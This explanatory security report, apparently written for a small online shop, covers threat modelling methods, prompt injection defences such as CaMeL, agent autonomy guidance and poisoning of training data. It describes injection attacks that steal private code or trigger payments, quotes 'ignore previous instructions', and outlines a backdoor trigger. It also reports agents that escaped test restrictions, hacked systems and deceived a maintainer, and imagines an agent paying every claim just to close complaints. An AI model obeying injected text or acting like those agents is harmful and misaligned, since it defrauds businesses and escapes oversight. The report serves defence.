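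An incomplete analysis can still improve a design. The third-year teams wrote requirements for login and access control before using STRIDE, and all of them assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation. There were only four teams, and no comparison group reviewed its requirements a second time without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the problem twice.

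### Do diagrams help?

Drawing a data flow diagram takes time, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the diagrams help analysts. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students the source code of two applications, one a week, and asked six questions about each. Each student had a diagram for only one of the applications. Students averaged 6.75 out of 9 with a diagram and 4.79 without one, a 41% improvement.

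Students answered questions such as which service checked users' permissions and whether certain connections used encryption. The diagrams had notes on such security features, so students could probably read some of the answers directly from the notes. The experiment is good evidence that a diagram helps newcomers understand an unfamiliar system, but the students didn't have to think of threats.

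Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, came closer to that task. They gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with invented ones. When students already had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between components in order, adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they told the threats apart. The students still considered data flow diagrams more useful when they had both. For a system as small as the shop's, a numbered list of flows in order may work about as well as a drawing.

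### Three AI-aware methods on one company's software

STRIDE's catalogue is older than prompt injection, so the shop might expect a method designed for AI systems to do better. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched for such methods in June 2025 and found 337 papers, eight of which described a suitable method. They tried three of these methods on a small company's system that turns customers' emails and PDF attachments into market reports. Three of the system's ten processes use language models.

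The AI-as-a-Service framework combines STRIDE with attacks from machine-learning research, such as model inversion. ADMIn organises its analysis around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram and uses software to help the analyst find threats to them. The researchers applied each method and compared its results with the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications.

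| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, leaked instructions, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
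| Weaknesses in the index behind retrieval | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Even the two better methods covered only four of the nine applicable categories. The AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection, which is a serious failure because the system feeds strangers' emails to a language model. The gap in supply-chain threats is also surprising, because the company gets its language models and much of its other software from Microsoft. None of the methods had a catalogue or diagram symbols to prompt an analyst to consider bought-in components.

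Some of the gaps may exist because the researchers analysed only the parts of the system that used AI. Improper output handling, for instance, often happens in the ordinary software that receives a model's answer.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven qualities, including effort, usefulness and fit with their existing work. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven. All three methods got their lowest marks for finding threats that arise from how people use and trust the system. One developer wrote of data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". When asked what would make them adopt a method, developers named templates, a short training session and a connection to the task-tracking software they already use.

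These ratings are first impressions from developers who had read a report on the results but hadn't applied any of the methods, so they were guessing how much effort each one takes. The researchers also had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to, and they compared the methods on only one system. The comparison is better evidence of gaps in the three catalogues than of which method a different company should choose.

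### Language models that write threat models

A language model can produce a list of threats in minutes, which removes the main burden that Scandariato and colleagues measured, the time the work takes. It is harder to establish whether the list is any good.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. The researchers used two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with security flaws for teaching and practice. AzureGoat runs on Microsoft's cloud and has 7 known flaws. VulnBank, an imitation bank with an AI customer-support assistant, has 63. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both to ThreMoLIA, their own tool built on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's established threat modelling tool, which works from a fixed library of threats. For each flaw, an expert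 then judged whether each tool had produced at least one threat that described it.

ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws in AzureGoat, while Microsoft's tool covered 4. In VulnBank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of 63 flaws at first and up to 54 when the researchers supplied more documentation, while Microsoft's tool covered 35. Two of ThreMoLIA's configurations combined covered 58, so separate runs found some different flaws. Microsoft's tool did well on traditional flaws such as poor handling of login sessions, but it missed all 10 flaws in the AI assistant. ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all 10.

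With the best configuration for each application, ThreMoLIA had a recall of 93% (65 out of 70), and Microsoft's tool had 56% (39 out of 70). This is impressive, but the people who built ThreMoLIA also ran the test, and they didn't count false alarms. They argue, correctly, that a threat can be valid even if it matches no known flaw, because the number of valid threats somebody could list is unlimited. But if false alarms aren't counted, a tool could raise its recall just by listing more threats. If a tool gave the shop 200 threats and each took five minutes to check, somebody would spend about 17 hours checking them.

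GPT-5 may also have seen the two applications in its training data. The researchers renamed both to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a test of threat modelling for cloud systems, warns that many security tests may not distinguish memorisation from understanding.

Comparisons with human analysts are less favourable to LLMs. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and a Claude Sonnet model on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs sped up the work and suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference data, but their results were less thorough and reliable than threat models written by experts. Current LLMs are considerably stronger, so the gap is probably smaller now.

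Some other tests are narrower than their titles suggest. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories each belonged to. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tried 52 configurations of eight models on the same kind of task. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently, and not by enough for reliable threat modelling. When the researchers supply the threat, a correct label doesn't show that the model would have thought of it. An analyst can also do good work with the "wrong" label, as long as the threat is listed.

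Other researchers use language models to score the output of threat modelling methods. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code, writes threats, attack trees and protections, and links each attack step to a catalogue of known techniques. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application across seven sample applications. A panel of language models, with some review by human experts, scored the threats, trees and protections at 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The panel accepted only 29% of the links to known techniques.

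Amazon's researchers traced the weak links to a small text-matching model. When they replaced the multi-stage system with a single request to the same language model, the panel accepted 63% of the links. The single request matched or beat the larger system on the quality of individual items, but was less comprehensive. A shop without a security team could therefore get a useful first draft from an ordinary chat assistant.

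Leo and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to mark leniently and favour their own output, so they added a checker that could lower scores but never raise them. This addresses lenient marking, but it can't catch a threat that the writer and all the judges have overlooked, because nothing in the text prompts a deduction.

The evaluation of ASTRIDE, the system that reads diagrams of AI agents, is weaker still. Bandara and colleagues call the system accurate, but the main figure they report is the *loss* during training:

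loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct next piece of text. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. A low loss means the model can closely reproduce the expected answers, which were computer-generated notes on computer-generated diagrams. The loss would be higher if the model described a real threat in different words, and lower if it repeated a mistake in the notes.

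The loss on diagrams held back from training was up to three times the loss on the training diagrams. Bandara and colleagues recognise this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned peculiarities of its examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They also show predictions from before and after training, in which one model first named only prompt injection and later added poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. Those additions are sensible, but a few examples can't establish how often the system is right, and the evaluation includes no precision, recall or comparison with experts.

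### When the answer key is incomplete

The studies checked their results against a method's own catalogue, OWASP's categories, experts' threat models or deliberately planted flaws, any of which can be misleading.

An expert's list of threats is an imperfect standard for marking. Adamov and colleagues point out that experts disagree, describe threats at different levels of detail and miss some altogether. If a language model finds a threat the expert missed, a marker who accepts only listed threats counts it as an error. But if the marker accepts anything plausible, hardly any threat can be marked wrong.

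Broad categories make it easy for a method to appear successful. In the comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a method gets credit for prompt injection whether it produces a general warning that "inputs may be malicious" or an account of how a hidden instruction gets from a PDF attachment into a customer's report. Only the second would help a developer decide what to change.

Planted flaws are real, but they are limited to the kinds that people think of planting. VulnBank is useful for testing whether a tool detects common mistakes in web applications, but less useful for testing whether anyone would foresee the shop's duplicate refunds, which can happen even when every component works correctly.

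All four answer keys also give every threat equal weight. Suppose that in one year the shop loses $14,400 to duplicate refunds, $6,000 to false claims about broken mugs and $3,000 to a leaked address, for a total of $23,400.

| | Problems foreseen | Recall | Share of losses foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model A | False claims and the leaked address | 2 of 3, or 67% | $9,000, or 38% |
| Threat model B | Duplicate refunds | 1 of 3, or 33% | $14,400, or 62% |

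Model A has twice the recall of model B, but model B would have been worth more to the shop. OWASP's list can't show this difference in value, because the cost of a duplicate refund depends on the shop's payment software and number of customers.

### A better test

A fairer test would compare what a team predicted at the design stage with what later went wrong. The team would date and lock its threat model before building anything. A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, would then look for weaknesses without having seen the predictions. For a year or two, the company would also record incidents and near misses, including those with no attacker. People who didn't know which method had produced which threat model would then match the predictions to the events.

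For each event that the threat model failed to predict, evaluators would need to find out why. The team may never have thought of it, or may have considered it and dismissed it as unlikely. Somebody may also have changed the system after the analysis. Only the first explanation clearly counts against the method used to find threats.

Threat models are hard to evaluate mainly because the fixes that a good one leads to prevent the incidents it predicted. If the shop predicts duplicate refunds and prevents them by giving every claim a number, a count of incidents won't show that the prediction was right. Researchers could partly solve this by counting blocked attempts, such as second payment requests that the refund service rejects, or by having the red team attack a copy of the system without the protections, but they would still miss successful attacks that nobody noticed.

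The test would also need many companies to supply enough incidents. If threat models had predicted half of 100 unrelated incidents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. A small shop might take decades to have 100 serious incidents, and its system would have changed many times by then.

No published study appears to have carried out such a test in full. The experiment with vulnerable applications comes closest, and Adamov and colleagues write that using known flaws to judge threat modelling at the design stage "has not been systematically explored". Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a chatbot after modelling its threats, but the fall in successful attacks measures how well their protections worked, not how many threats they had overlooked. Large software companies are much better placed to run the test because they hold years of threat models and incident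 records. Yet Scandariato and colleagues noted in 2015 that Microsoft, which used STRIDE on all its products, had never published figures on how effective it was.

In the meantime, the shop can get a rough idea of what it has missed by asking two people to list threats separately. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ threats on both lists

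If a developer lists 12 valid threats, the support manager lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so they have probably missed about four.

The formula assumes that the two people work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Some threats are more obvious than others, so both people tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones. The true total is therefore usually higher than the estimate. Using two runs of the same language model would make this problem worse, because both would miss the same threats. The second list should come from someone who sees different failures, such as the person who answers customers' complaints about refunds.

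## When is a language model too risky for the job?

Most of the threats in the shop's threat model have a lasting fix. For example, once every claim has a number, a lost confirmation can't cause a second refund. Prompt injection has no lasting fix, because the weakness comes from the way language models process text. The shop can make a successful attack less likely and limit the damage, but it must also decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

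### The inherently confusable deputy

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

In that older attack, SQL injection, somebody types a database command into a field meant for data. Suppose the shop's website finds orders by joining the words "find orders for" to whatever name a visitor types. A visitor who types a name followed by a command to list every customer may get the whole list. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database doesn't run the text as a command.

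A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The shop's instruction "sort this email" and a customer's sentence "approve my refund" reach it as tokens of the same kind. Developers can put markers around the customer's text, train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or use another program to look for attacks. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder, but they impose a separation that the technology itself lacks. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording "ignore previous instructions".

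David C compares the model to a *confused deputy*, a security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. For example, a customer who can't order a payment from a shop might try to trick the shop's assistant, which can, into ordering one. In ordinary software, developers can fix this by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't make that check reliably, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

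Passwords and access keys don't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The payment company would accept the assistant's key whether the shop or a fraudster had prompted the refund. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record the actions as those of a trusted agent.

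According to David C, developers should assume that anyone who can manipulate the model has direct access to every tool it can use. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after its protections, the job may be a poor use of a language model. David C also recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule taken from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". For example, if customers may ask only about their own orders, an assistant handling a customer's email should be able to read only that customer's orders.

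### Can better models answer the argument?

Nobody can currently guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection, but organisations often manage without guarantees. Shops, for example, tolerate some card fraud and shoplifting. If models became hard enough to fool, they could treat prompt injection the same way.

Defences have greatly reduced the success rate of attacks in tests. Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated banking, office and messaging systems, and plants hostile instructions in what it reads. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that enforces security rules on an agent from outside the model. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and no defence, attackers achieved their goal in 47.0% of cases. Kairos reduced this to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without it.

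Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, which require an agent to change its plans as it works. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and more than four times as often on AgentDyn. With the Kairos defence, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on AgentDyn, but the agent completed 37.1% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent.

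Real attackers can also adapt. According to Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), *The Attacker Moves Second* describes attacks that got past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor forecast of what a determined fraudster could achieve. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison considers even a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

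Some companies evidently consider the risk acceptable for certain jobs. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans. In this mode, the agent can take many actions without asking the user first. The decision shows Anthropic's confidence, but it is little evidence that the risk is acceptable in customer support, because a programmer has some control over which files and websites a coding agent reads, while the shop can't choose who emails it.

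Another reply to David C is that people are confusable too. The shop's employees will sometimes pay a refund to a good liar, so the shop should compare the model with them, not with a perfect clerk. But people and models fail differently. A story that fools one employee may make another suspicious, and the second can warn the first. Every copy of a model tends to respond to the same wording in the same way, so an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it many times. If the attacker knows which hosted model the shop uses, they can also rehearse on it in private.

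### What a 1% success rate adds up to

Suppose the shop receives ten hostile emails a month, and each has an independent chance p of fooling the assistant. Over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% in a month (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 70% in a year (1 − 0.99¹²⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in a month (10 attempts) | In a year (120 attempts) |
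|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 24% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the shop would need an attack success rate of less than about 1 in 12,000. This would be hard to show, because even if none of n test attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The shop would therefore need about 36,000 failed attacks in a row, and the result would hold only for attacks like those it tested.

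Whether a 70% chance is acceptable depends on what a successful attacker gets. If each success wins a $50 refund, the expected loss is only 120 × 0.01 × $50, or $60 a year. An attacker who finds wording that works reliably could repeat it despite the $50 cap, but the shop can limit automatic refunds to $300 a day in total and have someone check them every two days. It could then lose at most about $600 before somebody notices.

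A daily cap on refunds doesn't protect against a leak of customer records, and the shop couldn't get leaked records back. Suppose the assistant can search the records of all 40,000 customers and send replies by itself, and that a leak of the whole list would cost the shop $200,000. If the chance of that leak is 70% a year, the expected loss is $140,000 a year.

The calculation uses the same model, emails and success rate for both losses. If the program gave the assistant only the order a customer was writing about, and sent replies only to the address on that order, a successful attacker would learn almost nothing new. The shop would remove nearly all of the $140,000 risk without making the model harder to fool.

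### Removing one ingredient of an attack

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an attacker could use a model to steal data. The danger arises when an agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out, which could be as simple as loading an image or showing a link for somebody to click.

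Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which such attacks worked. One was GitHub's official MCP server, a connector that lets AI agents work with code stored on the site. An attacker could post a public bug report containing hidden instructions. When a developer's agent read the report, the instructions could make the agent open the developer's private code and copy parts of it into a proposed change that the attacker could read. The connector alone supplied all three ingredients of the attack: text from a stranger, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Willison says researchers found the flaw, and he doesn't report that criminals used it.

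Members of the public have also manipulated live systems. In 2023, a visitor got a US car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet for $1. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as an example of reputational harm. The dealer was embarrassed but didn't lose a car, because the chatbot couldn't complete a sale.

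The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

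If a job needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the organisation should have another reliable way to check them. Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. Its developers could remove A by letting it read emails only from trusted senders, remove B by running it without access to private data, or restrict C by having the user check each message before it goes out.

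The shop can't give up A, because it has to serve strangers. An assistant that drafts replies from order records has A and B, so a member of staff should send the replies. An assistant that pays refunds without seeing any private data could still pay a fraudster, even though it appears to comply with the rule because it has only A and C. This is why Willison objects to Meta's rule: untrusted input combined with the power to change something can be harmful even if there is no private data to steal.

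Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a compliant design can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule is most useful for rejecting designs, such as an unsupervised agent with all three properties, but an agent with only two may still be a bad idea.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build this in.

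| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the shop | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Each email leads to one of six queues | Get the wrong item picked |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | A manager asks for a summary of today's complaints by email | Distort the summary |
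| Map-reduce | A separate call to the model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer | Each call answers yes or no to "Is this about the recalled charger?", and code counts the answers | Change the answer for its own email |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The second model extracts an order number, which the first passes on without seeing it | Supply a false order number |
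| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads untrusted text, and the program then processes that text | The program fetches an order and puts a draft reply in a queue for approval | Alter the draft |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words after converting them into a request | Code looks up a delivery date, and the model writes a reply from the date alone | Choose the request, but not the wording of the reply |

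Each pattern reduces what the agent can do. An action selector, for instance, can't help a customer who needs an action that isn't on its list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be reliably safe. An agent for a single job can have much tighter restrictions.

Most of the patterns protect a model's choice of actions better than the content it writes. In the paper's case study of an email assistant, a hostile email can't make the assistant send extra messages if the assistant has already fixed its plan. But the email could still make it hide private information, in invisible characters, in the reply the user asked for. Even a careful user might approve such a reply. The shop's program should therefore strip invisible characters from every draft. Keeping other customers' data away from the model would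 be safer still, since the model can't hide information it has never received.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, protects both the choice of actions and their content. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the system corrects a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose a manager at the shop gives this instruction: "Send the courier a list of today's late parcels. The address is in their last email." In the dual LLM pattern, the model that reads the email has no tools, but hostile text in the email could make it return an attacker's address. The other model, which never sees the address, would then send the list there.

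CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A *privileged* model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python: fetch the courier's last email, find the address in it, look up the late parcels, and send the list.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To find the address, the program calls a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a set form, in this case an email address.
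4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an outside email, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy allows the shop to send lists only to addresses it already knows, the interpreter stops at an unfamiliar address and asks the manager.

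Hostile text can still fool the quarantined model, but it can't remove the tag. Ordinary code makes the final decision by applying the policy, however persuasive the email is.

This protection can prevent a system from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw, the researchers' proposed system, completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs, or 37.5%, with its policies switched on, about half as many as the researchers' own system.

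Both figures come from people promoting a rival system, and the first used an adapted version of CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a problem that better preparation can solve. An ordinary agent can work out how to read a tool's output after seeing it. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the program before seeing any output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which AgentDojo doesn't normally provide. Writing these descriptions is a small job that only needs doing once.

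Other losses come from the policies themselves. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that three of its test tasks require an agent to read an untrusted file and take an important action based on it. A strict policy has to block such tasks unless somebody vouches for the file. Automatic refunds have the same problem because the evidence comes from the person requesting the refund.

CaMeL's policy doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which is a better reason to trust CaMeL than the result of zero successes in 629 attacks. Even if those attacks were a fair sample of what criminals will try, the true success rate could be nearly 0.5%, which would give the shop's 120 attackers a 44% chance of at least one success in a year. Relying on a policy also limits what CaMeL can protect, because an attack goes through if the policy is wrong or if someone approves a bad request.

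Willison worries that users would have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who face constant requests for approval start saying yes to everything. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack in 2025, while he was jet-lagged.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they have to react to whatever appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for such agents. The basic version used about 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A fake cookie notice could still trick the agent into clicking it, and an additional check by other models did not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones.

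The shop can get much of CaMeL's protection while losing fewer tasks. CaMeL uses its privileged model to plan for requests that nobody has foreseen, but the shop handles every customer email in the same few steps. In the fixed workflow that the shop was already considering, a programmer writes those steps once, uses a model only to read the email, and puts the policy in the refund service.

### How much autonomy does the job need?

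Requiring a person's approval would stop many of these attacks, but agents are attractive mainly because they work without waiting for it. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies advised keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommended assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly, and putting resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

The advice to keep to low-risk tasks is stricter than the rest of the document, which also recommends human approval, short-lived credentials and approval by several agents for actions with serious consequences. Organisations that followed the advice strictly would have little use for those controls. The advice makes most sense as a default that an organisation should depart from only if it can explain why and has the controls in place. The agencies also want designers to ensure an agent approved for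 low-risk work can't move on to riskier work by itself.

The NCSC published interim guidance on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the guidance advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before they choose any controls. Teams often instead build the most autonomous agent they can and then look for ways to make it safe.

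The guidance distinguishes three degrees of human involvement, which the shop could apply to refunds:

- *Human in the loop*: an employee approves each refund before the payment goes out.
- *Human on the loop*: the refund service pays automatically after 24 hours, and an employee watches the list of pending payments and can cancel any of them.
- *Human out of the loop*: the refund service pays at once, and nobody reviews the payments.

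Suppose customers make 600 refund requests a month, and an employee who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to approve each one. Approval takes 20 hours and costs $600 a month, so full autonomy can't save the shop more than that. The 24-hour delay might save most of the $600 and still leave time to stop a fraud. The shop could also automate only the simplest refunds, such as those for parcels the courier has recorded as lost, and leave the rest to staff.

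After choosing a level of autonomy, the organisation should write down what the agent may do and any "red lines" it must not cross. The NCSC advises against relying on instructions alone, or on the model's built-in protections, to enforce these limits. During a long task, a system may shorten its record of earlier text to make room for more, which could remove a rule such as "never contact the customer directly". Developers can repeat important rules, but they should also enforce them with controls outside the model.

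Many of those controls are familiar from ordinary security. An agent should run in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks it can use, with network connections blocked unless the task requires them. It should have its own identity, so that the logs separate its actions from employees' actions, and its access keys should expire as soon as practical. A separate program can add a key to each request, so that the agent never has the key and can't reveal it. Turner also reports advice to begin experiments during office hours, when people are available to watch.

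Someone must always be able to stop the agent immediately. Closing the program may not be enough, because the agent might have other processes running, so the organisation should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. The shop needs a switch in the refund service that blocks every payment the assistant requests, and an employee on each shift who knows where the switch is.

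This is interim advice, and Mascellino notes that formal guidance will replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an earlier NCSC publication was more encouraging about agents for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks, but also told organisations to start small and plan for failure.

### Agents that cause trouble without an attacker

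An agent can also do harm when nobody has tried to manipulate it. *Cyber roundup* (July 2026), from the UK-based accountancy body ICAEW, reported that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their restrictions during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

Soon afterwards, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unapproved actions on the open internet. According to Scientific American, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one using GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that an agent tried to persuade a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. The institute said it had never seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person.

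The incidents show that an agent may pursue an ordinary goal in ways its operators never intended. But these agents had hacking tasks and the means to carry them out, so the incidents aren't evidence that an email assistant is likely to attack another company. A later edition of ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* notes that the institute hadn't restricted its agents' access to the open internet, and that human review helped to limit the damage.

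An agent in the shop could also go wrong less dramatically. If it is told to reduce the number of open complaints, it might pay every claim because that closes them fastest. The checks in the refund service would catch this because they apply to every request, whatever caused it, while a filter for hostile emails would miss it because no hostile email is involved. This is another reason for the shop to spend money on limiting what the assistant can do before spending more on detecting attacks.

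### Refuse, narrow or accept

For each version of the assistant, the shop can assume that an attacker chooses everything the model outputs, and work out the worst that could happen before somebody noticed and stopped it. It can then apply this rule:

- Accept the use if the shop could afford that outcome several times a year and nobody would suffer serious or permanent harm.
- Narrow the use if the outcome is unacceptable but the shop can remove the data, tool or freedom that makes it possible. The narrower version must still be worth more than the best option without a model.
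- Refuse the use if the job can't be done without the dangerous access, and neither code nor a person can reliably check each action before it takes effect.

| Version of the assistant | Worst outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts each email separately | The attacker's own email reaches the wrong queue | Accept |
| Drafts replies and can search all order records | Another customer's details appear in a reply | Narrow: code supplies only the relevant order, and staff send the reply |
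| Decides on refunds of up to $50 and pays them | Repeated thefts, with no limit on the total | Narrow: the model extracts the details of the claim, and code applies the refund policy and a daily limit |
| Searches all customer records and answers emails with no review | The whole customer list leaks | Refuse |

The shop could make the last version safe enough to use only by removing the free search or having staff read every reply, and either change would turn it into the drafting assistant. If a manager insists on keeping both the search and the speed, the shop should leave those emails to its staff.

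## What risks come with training or fine-tuning a model?

The limits in the shop's refund service apply whatever the model outputs, so they would still work if the shop trained the model itself. But training gives attackers a second way to attack the system, through the examples the model learns from, and it can store customers' details in the model's weights.

| Project | What the developer controls | What the developer must now protect |
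|---|---|---|
| Training a large language model from nothing | The data, the design and all later training | More text than anyone can read, the training computers and very valuable weights |
| Training a small model for one task | Every example and label, and the list of possible outputs | The labelled examples, the work of the people who label them, and the model file |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | The added examples, which shape the model's tone, format and habits | Those examples, the new weights or the account that gives access to them, and the good behaviour that the original developer trained in |

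The shop can't realistically train a language model from scratch on its own emails. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (another name for a weight), so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. If the shop's emails average 200 tokens, its inbox supplies 4 million tokens a month, and collecting enough would take about 5,400 years. Developers of large models need so much text that they take most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish.

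A small email sorter needs only a few thousand examples, which staff can check. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles*, a model with more capacity than its dataset needs is more likely to memorise training data and behave unreliably on unfamiliar inputs, so keeping the sorter simple can reduce these risks.

If the shop fine-tuned a model, it could read all the examples it added, but the model would keep everything it had already learned, including any backdoor.

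### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data that an attacker controls. If that percentage determined whether poisoning worked, large models would be hard to poison, because an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to control 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. With three runs of each combination,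 they trained 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token in the text. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, about as hard to predict as a random choice between 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

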